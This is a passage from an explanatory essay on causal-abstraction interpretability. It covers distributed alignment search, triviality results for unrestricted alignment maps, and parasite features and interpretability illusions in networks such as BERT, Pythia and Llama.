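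2. Start with some rotation of that layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base and a source up to the chosen layer and rotate both sets of activations. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, rotate back, and let the run finish.
4. Compare the network's answer with the one the algorithm gives under the same swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to bring the two closer. Repeat for many pairs.
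5. Score the finished rotation by interchange-intervention accuracy, preferably on pairs that the search did not use.

For a single variable, *Arithmetic in the Wild* writes the swap as

$$h' = h_b + R\,(R^{\top}h_s - R^{\top}h_b)$$

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one. Multiplying by Rᵀ gives the coordinates along those directions, so the formula removes the base's coordinates and puts in the source's. Everything at right angles to them stays as it was. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version with a leftover set of dimensions for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

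### What the search found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million hierarchical-equality problems. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the network scored 100% on objects it had not seen. They then searched its layers for three different algorithms: the three-gate circuit, one that stores only whether the first pair matches, and one that stores only the identity of the first object. The last two compute everything else in the final step. All three solve the task, so the network's accuracy doesn't show which of them, if any, it uses.

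For each algorithm they generated 640,000 swaps, balanced between "yes" and "no", so a location that plays no part should score about 50%. These are the scores for a network with 16 units per layer and eight dimensions per variable. The last two rows are for attempts to find the three-gate circuit in whole units, without a rotation.

| Hypothesis and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
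| Both verdicts, rotated | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| First verdict only, rotated | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object, rotated | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| Both verdicts, blocks of adjacent units | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Both verdicts, whole units nearest to the rotation | 73% | 56% | 48% |

Layer 1 encodes both verdicts in only a few dimensions. The score is 88% with one dimension for each verdict and 97% with two. Scores fall sharply after that layer, presumably because the network has begun to combine the verdicts into an answer. A wider network, with 32 units per layer, gave similar results and peaked at 99%.

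The scores come from the same 640,000 swaps that the search used to fit the rotation. Overfitting is unlikely, though, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise that many swaps.

The hypothesis in the second row should have scored about 100% rather than 90%, because a rotation that lets researchers swap either verdict also lets them swap the first one alone. The search most likely missed the better rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the search's starting point matters, and they report the best of three runs. So a mediocre score is weaker evidence against an algorithm than it appears.

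We can be less sure than the table suggests that the match exists only after rotation, because the search without a rotation covered only blocks of neighbouring units. There are 12,870 ways to split 16 units into two halves, and at the paper's reported speed of about one second per attempt, testing them all would have taken less than four hours. With 32 units, it would take about 19 years.

Still, there are good reasons to expect a spread-out code. Training rewards correct answers, whether or not each verdict has its own units. Every unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum over the whole layer, so it can combine a verdict spread over sixteen units as easily as one spread over two. Researchers in the 1980s had already found that trained networks tend to develop such overlapping codes.

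Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the dimensions carrying the "first verdict" stored a verdict or the objects themselves, not yet compared. They fixed the rotation and learned a second one within those dimensions to look for the identity of the first object. It scored 51%, no better than chance. These dimensions apparently store whether the two objects match, but not which objects they are.

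The same check had a different outcome for BERT. The researchers trained it to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the answer. A simple algorithm for this task works out whether one word entails the other, checks for "not", and reverses the verdict if it finds one. In layer 9 this algorithm matched BERT on every swap, with 256 dimensions for each variable. But inside the dimensions that supposedly held the relation between the words, a further rotation found the identity of a single word with 98% accuracy. BERT was storing the two words side by side, so swapping both words also swapped their relation. It is therefore an overstatement to say that layer 9 represents that a taxi is a car.

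In the original version of the method, researchers had to find the right number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number during the search, and applied it to a larger model, the language model Alpaca.

In 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild* used distributed alignment search on Llama-3.1-8B, with questions such as which month is six months after August. Just before one step of layer 18, swapping activations could change the month or the number of months separately, with over 95% accuracy. Just after that step, accuracy for the month fell by about 80 points, and swaps could change the answer instead. Although Llama arranges the months in a circle, it evidently adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into a month, rather than moving six places round the circle. Copying the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question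 about months usually makes it answer "February".

### A circuit with no gate for the second pair

Geiger, Harding and Icard use the name M* for their second circuit, the one with no variable for the second pair. In full:

- D₁ = (A₁ same as A₂)
- D₂ = the final answer, computed directly from all four items
- C = D₂

M* gives the same answer as the three-gate circuit on every input. But D₁ has no influence on M*'s answer, like the unused running sum in the one-step adding network. If we run M* on 1, 1, 0, 1 and change D₁ from 1 to 0, it still answers "no", whereas the three-gate circuit would switch to "yes".

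But an alignment map can recover the missing verdict, because B₂ = (D₁ same as D₂). Under that map, the earlier swap proceeds as follows.

1. On the base, D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which the map converts to B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0.
2. Replace B₁ with the source's value, 0, and leave B₂ alone.
3. Convert back. D₁ is now 0, and D₂ is (B₁ same as B₂), which is 1.

M* outputs the value of D₂, "yes", as the three-gate circuit predicts, and all the other swaps work too. But the comparison of the two verdicts took place in the map rather than in M*. Step 3 wrote the new answer directly into D₂, and M* only copied it to its output.

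Geiger, Harding and Icard are still inclined to count M* as an implementation, provided that this map is among those permitted. They hold that explaining something causally means being able to say how it would have behaved under different conditions, and knowing how to change it. The map fully meets that standard, because it specifies how to bring about every change that the three-gate circuit describes, and each verdict can change without disturbing the other. They see no purely causal reason to require more.

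That position is consistent, but if any invertible map is allowed, then under mild conditions every network implements every algorithm, as Geiger, Harding and Icard concede in discussing a theorem by Sutter and colleagues. We therefore learn very little from the claim that the network implements the three-gate circuit unless we also know which maps were allowed.

### The case for linear maps

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. This restriction excludes the map for M*, because after a linear swap, D₂ would be a sum of two terms, one from the source and one from the base. The source's term is u₁ if its first pair matches and u₀ if it doesn't, and the base's term is v₁ if its second pair matches and v₀ if it doesn't. The circuit has to output "yes" for u₁ + v₁ and u₀ + v₀, and "no" for u₁ + v₀ and u₀ + v₁.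 If "yes" means that D₂ is above some threshold, the two "yes" sums must add up to more than the two "no" sums. But both totals equal u₀ + u₁ + v₀ + v₁, so no linear map can work.

A linear map can't compare the two verdicts by itself, so if a swap made through a linear map succeeds, a later part of the network must compare them. In the trained network, the verdicts were in layer 1, so later layers could still do this. This seems to me the best argument for using only linear maps, although in larger models even linear maps can exploit links that the model does not normally use.

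Assuming linearity also makes practical sense. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations before it, so it can use information in linear form immediately. Neuroscientists reason similarly that if researchers can decode a signal from the brain linearly, other brain areas could plausibly read it. Geiger, Harding and Icard also list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and the truth of statements in which linear maps were enough.

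They also list some apparent exceptions. The clearest comes from Csordás and colleagues, who in 2024 trained small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) to repeat lists of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the list as a magnitude. If the same symbol appeared twice, both copies lay along one line at different scales. No fixed set of directions held "the symbol in third place", so a rotation could not isolate it.

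The evidence from Othello is less clear. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small language model trained on game records represented the board non-linearly, but Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear description worked. Llama's circle of months is not an exception, because although a circle needs more than one dimension, swapping several dimensions together is still a linear operation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used eight dimensions for the months of the year.

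Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model encodes non-linearly. This is only weak evidence that such codes are absent, because most of the studies they cite looked only for linear codes and so would not have found any other kind. Some neuroscientists consider the restriction to linear maps too permissive, while others consider it too strict. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prefer to leave linearity out of the definition and treat it as a hypothesis that experiments could refute.

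### Implementing and explaining

Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute the feeling that M* doesn't really check the second pair to what people want from an explanation. They think a map that gives full control is all one could ask for when the device is fixed and the list of inputs is complete. But researchers are almost never in that position. They see a small sample of what a system does and want to know how it will handle new cases, or how it will change with further training. Often they can't say exactly what the task includes.

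Their example is a child who passes the task with shapes in the first pair and faces in the second. If she is using the three-gate circuit and can already tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, because she can feed the arrows into A₃ and A₄ and the gate that compared the faces will compare the arrows. If she fails, her B₂ probably stood for something narrower than sameness, perhaps only "same expression". A child built like M* has no such gate to reuse, so the three-gate description gives no reason to expect her to succeed with arrows, even though it fits everything she did with faces.

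Language models provide a real case of this kind. Researchers have traced how they decide, for example, whether a price lies between two numbers. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that variables located with linear maps help to predict whether a model will correctly answer unfamiliar versions of a task, such as the same question with prices in Turkish lira. A model tends to succeed when it handles the new input with an algorithm it already has.

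On this view, an algorithm explains a network's success if the match between the two still holds on inputs that were not used to find it. The equality network meets part of that standard, since it answers correctly for objects that were not in its training data. Researchers can test whether the verdicts found in layer 1 are the reason by making the same swaps with new objects.

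## Untrained networks that pass the same test

Philosophers were debating overly permissive maps long before anyone trained an alignment map. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in much less detail, using the wall behind him as his example. If running the right program is enough for having a mind, Putnam's result implies that every rock has one. Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the foundation for a theory of the mind.

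### Putnam's rock

A small version of the construction uses only a rock and a thermometer. Suppose a traffic light changes once a minute, from red to green to amber and back to red, while a rock warms in the sun.

| Time | Temperature of the rock | State of the light |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 20.0° | red |
| 12:01 | 20.2° | green |
| 12:02 | 20.5° | amber |
| 12:03 | 20.7° | red |
| 12:04 | 21.0° | green |
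| 12:05 | 21.1° | amber |

Let "red" mean that the rock is at 20.0° or 20.7°, "green" that it is at 20.2° or 21.0°, and "amber" that it is at 20.5° or 21.1°. Under this map, the rock passes through the traffic light's states in the right order. We could match any other automaton without inputs the same way, because we choose the map after reading the thermometer. Putnam used the rock's complete physical state instead of its temperature. He argued that this state never repeats, since radiation from natural clocks reaches every ordinary object, so we never have to give one state two labels.

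Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that the rock merely happened to follow the traffic light's sequence. If a cloud had passed at 12:02, the rock might have cooled from 20.5° to 20.2°, and amber would have led to green. To implement the traffic light, the rock has to go from amber to red no matter how it reached amber. Chalmers does not object that "20.0° or 20.7°" is an unnatural state, because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

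The map also leaves out any state that the run did not reach. A real traffic light might have a fault state from which it resets to red, but no temperature in the table corresponds to that state. Putnam therefore matched only a trace of the automaton, the list of states it passes through on one run. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a reply to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) makes only the weaker claim that every open system implements a trace over a finite time. He denies that it matters what the system would have done under other conditions.

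Chalmers then shows that his own objection is easy to get round. Suppose the rock contains a clock that keeps running in any weather, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, clock readings 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for red, green, amber and red, and so on. With the dial at 2, reading 1 stands for the fault state, readings 2 and 3 stand for red and green, and so on. Every state of the traffic light now has a counterpart that reliably leads to the right successor, so any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs. Dials are also common, since even a mark on a rock can serve as one.

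Chalmers's remedy is to use more structured automata, called combinatorial state automata, in which each state is a list of separate components. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's summary, a system implements such an automaton only if it divides into parts that correspond to the components, and those parts affect one another as the automaton's rules require. A clock and a dial are no longer enough, because each pair of readings stands for a whole state rather than for its separate components. But the philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that some systems still implement several complex automata at the same time. If computation is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds.

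### A theorem about alignment maps

Constructive abstraction makes a similar demand, with a separate group of units for each variable. Alignment maps relax it by letting researchers re-describe the activations before dividing them up. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without limits on the re-description, something like Putnam's conclusion returns. In the notation used for interchange-intervention accuracy, they show that for any algorithm A and any network N that meet certain conditions, there is an alignment map φ such that

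$$N^{\varphi}_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$$

for every base b and source s, where the superscript means that the swap takes place in the description given by φ. The same holds for swaps of several variables at once, and for swaps whose values come from runs with earlier swaps. The theorem has five conditions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of arbitrary real numbers.
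- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Untrained transformers almost certainly satisfy this if their activations have unlimited precision, whereas ReLU units and narrow layers can violate it.
- From every layer, the rest of the network can reach every answer, meaning that some setting of the activations makes that answer the clear winner. A language model with a large vocabulary could in theory have words it can never output, but this seems to be rare.
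- The network is large enough to give each variable a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

None of these conditions concerns how the network solves the task. The proof is easiest to follow for a network that adds three digits correctly, by any method, and has a layer of two units. We can number its thousand inputs from 0 to 999, so that the digits 1, 2, 3 are input 123. Under the following map, the network implements the running-sum algorithm.

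1. Re-describe the activations for input n as the pair (n, n). This is possible because no two inputs share the same activations. The first number will carry the running sum, and the second is the spare.
2. Swap the running sum from 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3. The pair (123, 123) becomes (456, 123).
3. Convert the new pair back into activations. No ordinary run produces (456, 123), so we may choose what it stands for. Its first number identifies the source, which has a running sum of 9, and its second identifies the base, which has a third digit of 3. The algorithm therefore predicts 12, and we pick some unused activations from which the network outputs 12.
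4. Do the same for the other 998,999 mixed pairs.

A small enough change to a layer's activations leaves the network's answer unchanged, so a whole region of activations leads to each answer. Every mixed pair can therefore have its own point in the right region. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer, and it works even for an infinite list of inputs because a continuous region has more points than any list.

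The map now contains the algorithm's output for every possible swap. The network only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to output every total. With a different map, the same network would implement the algorithm that adds y and z first.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the result as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. Putnam's map fails when a cloud passes, but this one is built to hold under every swap and gives each variable its own coordinate. Chalmers might reply that a coordinate in someone's re-description is not a part of the system. But a rule that strict would also exclude the trained equality network, because the search found that network's verdicts only after a rotation.

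### Scores before and after training

A map can be proved to exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps, using three kinds. The simplest kind left the activations unchanged and picked out individual units. The linear maps were those of distributed alignment search. The non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, in which every layer has an exact inverse, and adding layers or units made them more complex. All the scores come from problems not used in the search.

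The first experiment used the equality task and a trained three-layer network like the one Geiger, Wu and colleagues had studied. The scores for the verdicts again fell sharply in deeper layers with linear maps, but were almost perfect in every layer with a ten-layer non-linear map. The finding that the verdicts are in layer 1 therefore depends on using linear maps.

They then repeated the search on the first layer of an untrained network, whose weights were still random. The most complex map scored over 80% in the best of five runs, on a task where chance is about 50%. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores.

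The language models were from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. The mango sentence has the order ABBA, so if we swap in the variable's value from an ABAB sentence, the algorithm predicts "Kristi".

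Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned this task. Yet untrained models of every size scored 100% on the test when it used a non-linear map on the middle layer. The two smaller models scored lower after full training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models point in similar directions, which makes the information in them harder to extract. That would fit the theorem, which requires different inputs to produce different activations.

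They also tested the largest model at different stages of training. It began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A four-layer map did nearly as well, except for a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been relying on word frequencies and largely ignoring context. Maps with one or two layers eventually reached perfect scores. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Training therefore reduced how complex a map had to be to score well.

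### How a model that fails the task can score 100%

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, which the untrained models do not. But the proof uses this assumption only for runs without a swap. An alignment map can't affect those runs, because converting activations and then converting them back leaves them unchanged. After a swap, however, the conversion back can produce activations that lead to any answer.

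An untrained Pythia model given the mango sentence has no tendency to answer "Juana". After a swap, it can still output "Kristi", as the algorithm predicts, because the map supplies activations that lead to "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy counts only the runs with swaps, so a model that fails the task can still get a perfect score. Sutter and colleagues report the model's ordinary accuracy separately.

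When two sentences have the same name order, the algorithm predicts that a swap between them will change nothing, so the answer to the mango sentence should still be "Juana". But if an untrained model got that sentence wrong before the swap, the swap counts as a success only if the model then gets it right, and any such improvement comes from the map.

The untrained models do not implement the algorithm under the formal definition, because the definition also covers ordinary runs. Researchers can rule them out by checking ordinary accuracy. This check does not help with a trained network that solves the task, because the theorem then matches the network to every algorithm for the task that it has room for.

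### The maps that training did not find

Sutter and colleagues tried three algorithms on the equality task. For two of them, the learned maps were nearly perfect. For the third, which stores the identity of the first object, scores stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the trained network does keep the object's identity in its activations, so Sutter and colleagues attribute the low scores to the limited capacity of their reversible networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps, but this applies only to the third algorithm.

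Maps for the language models failed in a different way. They scored low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the training sentences. The maps had apparently learned about particular names rather than a general way to read the order of names from the activations. The theorem does not guarantee better results, since a table for a fixed list of inputs does not specify outputs for any others.

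Unfamiliar inputs do not always expose a map of this kind. The objects in the equality task are lists of random numbers, so the held-out problems almost certainly contained new objects, yet the map for the untrained network still scored over 80%. The map is a reversible neural network, which can itself learn to compare objects, and it had probably learned much of the task that it was supposed to find in the network under study.

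### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply is to allow fewer maps, but Sutter and colleagues point out that any choice of maps assumes something about how networks encode information. Looking for variables in whole units assumes that individual units are special, and using linear maps assumes that variables correspond to directions. They recommend deciding case by case, since researchers with reason to think that a feature is linear may do well to use linear maps, while others may have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. The circuit M* gives a separate reason to prefer linear maps, because a linear map cannot compare the circuit's two verdicts in place of the circuit.

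The reply is somewhat circular, however, because researchers hope to learn from causal tests how networks encode information, and this restriction makes them assume an answer. The training curves seem to support linear encoding, because only the linear scores closely followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot turn it into an argument. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

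Linear maps also don't always single out one algorithm. Suppose a network copies x, y and z into three hidden units and its output unit adds all three at once, so no unit holds a partial sum. Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input be 4, 5, 8.

- One linear map re-describes the units as x + y, x − y and z. Replacing x + y with the source's 9 and converting back gives 4, 5 and 3, so the output is 12. The algorithm that adds x and y first predicts 9 + 3 = 12.
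- Another linear map uses x, y + z and y − z. Replacing y + z with the source's 13 gives 1, 6 and 7, so the output is 14. The algorithm that adds y and z first predicts 1 + 13 = 14.

Both algorithms pass every swap, although the network adds the digits in a single step. The check that revealed that BERT was storing two words side by side would not help here, because the swapped dimension contains only the sum.

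In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) reported that this sort of ambiguity also arises outside contrived cases. Several algorithms can match the same small network, and one algorithm can match it in several places. The ambiguity also arises when researchers begin with a circuit, a small set of components that produces the behaviour, and then look for an algorithm to describe it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) summarise the relation between algorithms and circuits as many-to-many.

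Sun and Toneva respond by asking the easier question of whether two models work in the same way, which they try to answer without identifying the algorithm. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. With unrestricted maps, all the algorithms for a task would tend to count as equivalent, so their procedure compares activations using linear maps. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other model. The score is close to 1 if this comparison does not distinguish the models.

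They tested the procedure on transformers built by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the designs sorted the list and two counted its members. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting ones. On indirect object identification, models scored 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families. So the algorithms left recognisable differences in the activations, at least when the comparison was linear.

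### Charging for complexity

Another option is to allow any map but penalise complex ones. Researchers who trained probes had a similar argument around 2020, because a complex enough probe can memorise the right answers instead of finding them in the activations. Some controlled for how much a probe could memorise, while others reported its accuracy at each level of complexity or measured the length of the description it needed. Arora and colleagues have since applied the memorisation control to causal tests. Sutter and colleagues observe that the probing researchers never agreed on a solution.

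Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. With simple maps, researchers may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but with complex maps they can find almost any variable in almost any network. Nobody has a principled rule for how much accuracy should justify a given level of complexity in the map.

Measuring a map's complexity would not fully solve the problem, because even a very simple map can supply a computation that the network lacks. The map for M* needs only one gate, but that gate makes the comparison missing from M*. A more modest use of complexity is to try the same kind of map on trained and untrained copies of a network. If it scores equally well on both, the score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

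### Control and prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementation, which places no limit on the maps. They see the proof as a method for controlling a network. They compare the theorem with a family of results, going back to Conant and Ashby in 1970, in which an agent's successful behaviour alone implies that some matching structure must exist inside it. Those results also place no restriction on the mapping, and they don't specify how the agent represents anything.

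The theorem has little practical use, because applying it requires knowing the network's activations on every input and already having the algorithm's answer to every swap. But it clarifies that, when any map is allowed, saying only that a network implements an algorithm means that suitable interventions exist.

Geiger, Harding and Icard call an algorithm explanatory only if it also helps to predict behaviour on new inputs, as with the child and the arrows. They argue that this requires variables in a form that the network itself uses, so that new inputs set them correctly during ordinary processing. The untrained equality network lacks such variables. Its map predicts fairly well what the network will output after a swap, even for new objects, but gives no information about what the network will output when nobody intervenes.

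The best evidence that some matches do support such predictions comes from Huang and colleagues, who used variables located with linear maps to predict whether models would handle variants such as prices in Turkish lira. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that these variables helped even on variants where other ways of predicting a model's behaviour could fail.

These predictions are about how a model behaves without intervention, so a map that only inserts the right answer after a swap would not help make them. The results also give researchers a reason to prefer linear maps without assuming that the encoding is linear, although the same reason would support a non-linear map that predicted equally well.

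More than one algorithm can correctly predict a network's outputs. For the network that adds three digits in a single step, "it adds x and y first" and "it adds y and z first" both correctly predict the total for every input.

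## Links the model does not use that still pass the test

A linear map can't itself compare two results the network has computed, which is one reason most researchers use only linear maps. But it can join two directions that have no connection in the network's ordinary processing. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a parasite feature when one direction separates inputs by some property and the other steers the output. Swapping values along the combined direction makes a difference between two inputs change the output, so the network seems to contain a variable that it lacks.

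### A neuron that records gender

Their thought experiment starts with a language model that has learned English subject-verb agreement, so it continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Someone adds a neuron that outputs −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. The description to test is that the model gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. This is false, since the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is".

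Write g for the gender neuron and n for the activation along the direction that sets the verb's number. The verb is singular when n is negative and plural when it is positive. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so let n be −0.5 for both. Rotating by 45 degrees re-describes g and n as

$$a = \frac{g+n}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = \frac{n-g}{\sqrt2}$$

With the man as the base and the woman as the source, the swap has three steps.

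1. Convert both. The man has a = −1.5/√2 and b = 0.5/√2, and the woman has a = 0.5/√2 and b = −1.5/√2.
2. Replace the man's a with the woman's and leave b alone.
3. Convert back. Now g is 0 and n is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

The model outputs "are", as the false description predicts, although neither input has a plural subject. Swapping g or n alone would have no effect, because the model does not use g and both inputs have the same n. Only swapping the rotated coordinate lets a difference in gender change n.

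The other combinations of base and source work as follows.

| Base | Source | n after the swap | Verb | Description predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | +0.5 | are | are |
| woman | man | −1.5 | is | is |
| man | another man | −0.5 | is | is |
| woman | another woman | −0.5 | is | are |

The last row fails because the two women have the same g and n, so the model still gives its ordinary output, "is", after the swap, whichever map is used. As with the untrained Pythia models, checking the ordinary answers is enough to reject the description.

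The same gap affects the main theorem. Sutter and colleagues set out to prove that if a network has a separating direction and a steering direction, and its activations are spread out enough, then some invertible linear map makes the network match an algorithm that links the two. But for inputs that share the property, their proof shows only that the swap leaves the output unchanged. That matches the algorithm only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers in ordinary runs. The theorem needs this as an extra condition, which the gender rule doesn't meet. A network that adds correctly meets it for any algorithm that performs addition, so addition is the more worrying case.

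### Amplifying a weak signal

Suppose the gender neuron g held only −0.1 or +0.1. No rotation of g and n can move n by more than half the difference in g, so n could now move by at most 0.1. The man's n would reach at most −0.4, and the verb would stay singular.

Other linear maps don't have this limit. If the coordinates are g and n − 5g, the man has −0.1 and 0. Replacing his g with the woman's 0.1 and converting back gives n = 0 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the verb becomes "are". In general, swapping one coordinate of a linear map changes the base's activations h_b to

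$$h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b\rangle\, w$$

where h_s holds the source's activations, r is the direction along which the map measures the difference between the two inputs, and w is the direction in which it pushes the base. A rotation must use the same direction for both. A general linear map can measure gender and push on number as hard as it likes.

The push also magnifies small differences between subjects of the same gender. The theorem therefore requires each group's spread along the separating direction to be small compared with the group's distance from the point where the output changes. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, but it requires a stronger separating signal.

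### Verbs and sums

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in trained models, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the activations and then applies an invertible linear transformation to two of the new coordinates. The swap replaces one of those two.

They tested the gender rule on Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion weights, using 400 training pairs and 50 test pairs. For pairs of the same gender, they trained the map to leave the verb unchanged, even where the rule calls for a plural. The experiment therefore tests only part of the rule, namely whether a change of gender can control the verb. They found that it can, and the new maps had stronger effects than rotations.

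The researchers repeated the test on two other models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5b, the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb against the other by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 12 for both kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues leave open why rotations did so well there. The links found with rotations may also be ones the model does not use, since gender has no ordinary role in choosing between "is" and "are". These factors measure changes in odds rather than accuracy, so if "is" starts out a hundred times likelier than "are", a 17-fold shift towards "are" still leaves "is" more likely.

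For addition, the proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether the total exceeds 9, and adds the resulting carry to the tens. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry of 1, while 18 + 11 = 29 has a carry of 0. Replacing the carry in a run on the first sum with the carry from the second should therefore change the answer to 81. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of such problems correctly, but earlier work by Mueller and colleagues had failed to locate the carry with rotations. The more flexible maps succeeded, and without further checks a researcher might have reported finding the carry.

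### Testing the carry

Sutter and colleagues first tested whether the carry could control other changes to the answer by training maps to shift the total by each number from 1 to 9 when the carry changed. With a shift of 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 88. All nine of these false variables scored at least 96.6% in layer 20, so a high score for the correct shift of 10 is poor evidence that Llama contains a carry variable there. These results don't prove that the map for 10 relies on a link the model does not use, because maps flexible enough to create nine false links would presumably also find a real one.

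More direct evidence comes from the two coordinates that the map had transformed. The researchers moved randomly chosen problems to points all over the plane defined by these coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Problems with a carry and problems without one formed separate groups, but both groups lay in a region where moving a problem did not change its answer. Moving a problem without a carry to where the carry problems normally lie therefore had no effect on the answer. The answer rose or fell by 10 only at positions to either side of both groups.

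The gender example behaves the same way. Swapping both a and b gives the man the woman's position in the plane, and n is still −0.5. By comparison, when Sutter and colleagues mapped ordinary agreement between a verb and a singular or plural subject, each group of subjects lay in the region that produces the matching verb.

Finally, they deleted the plane from Llama's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1% on average. Llama evidently doesn't depend much on this plane to add, although later layers can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. Llama must still handle carries, and Sutter and colleagues note that it might represent them non-linearly.

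A trained map can also make a sentence's topic control how Llama judges its sentiment. Llama normally judges "The concert was impressive and rewarding" by its adjectives. After training on other nouns and adjectives, the map could use the difference between food and entertainment to change that judgement, shifting the odds by a factor of about 37. The map had evidently learned more than a list of particular words, so testing on held-out inputs doesn't rule out a link the model does not use.

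Sutter and colleagues ask researchers who use flexible maps to check whether the model uses the apparent link, but they don't advise giving up such maps. Testing an absurd control variable is an easy first check, because only the predicted answers need to change.

### An earlier dispute

A similar argument had begun with Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They built a network with three hidden units, whose output equals its input x:

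- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x
- output = 2h₂ + h₃

The input x affects the output only through h₃. The unit h₁ holds the value of x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the component along the diagonal halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden units from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ gives the same output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the successful swap seems to locate x in a direction that normally has no effect on the output.

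Makelov and colleagues then looked for an illusion in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a task where the answer is the name that is not repeated. Earlier research had found that some components compute the position of the repeated name and later ones use it. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this position in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. They did the same in the feed-forward block of layer 8, a small network within the layer that seemed to contribute little to the task.

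The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, as intended.

| What the swap replaces | Residual stream | Feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 141% | 47% |
| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 128% | 14% |
| All the activations at that location | 124% | −8% |

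The block has 3,072 hidden units feeding 768 outputs, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. The direction found there depended heavily on those dimensions. Replacing the whole block's activations, which should also transfer any name position stored there, slightly strengthened the correct answer. When Makelov and colleagues gave the block random weights, they found a direction with a stronger effect.

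Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that inputs vary a network's activations in many directions, including some that later weights ignore, so a faithful representation may lie partly in the ignored directions. They calculate that removing the ignored part from h₃ reduces the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject even the direction that carries the signal.

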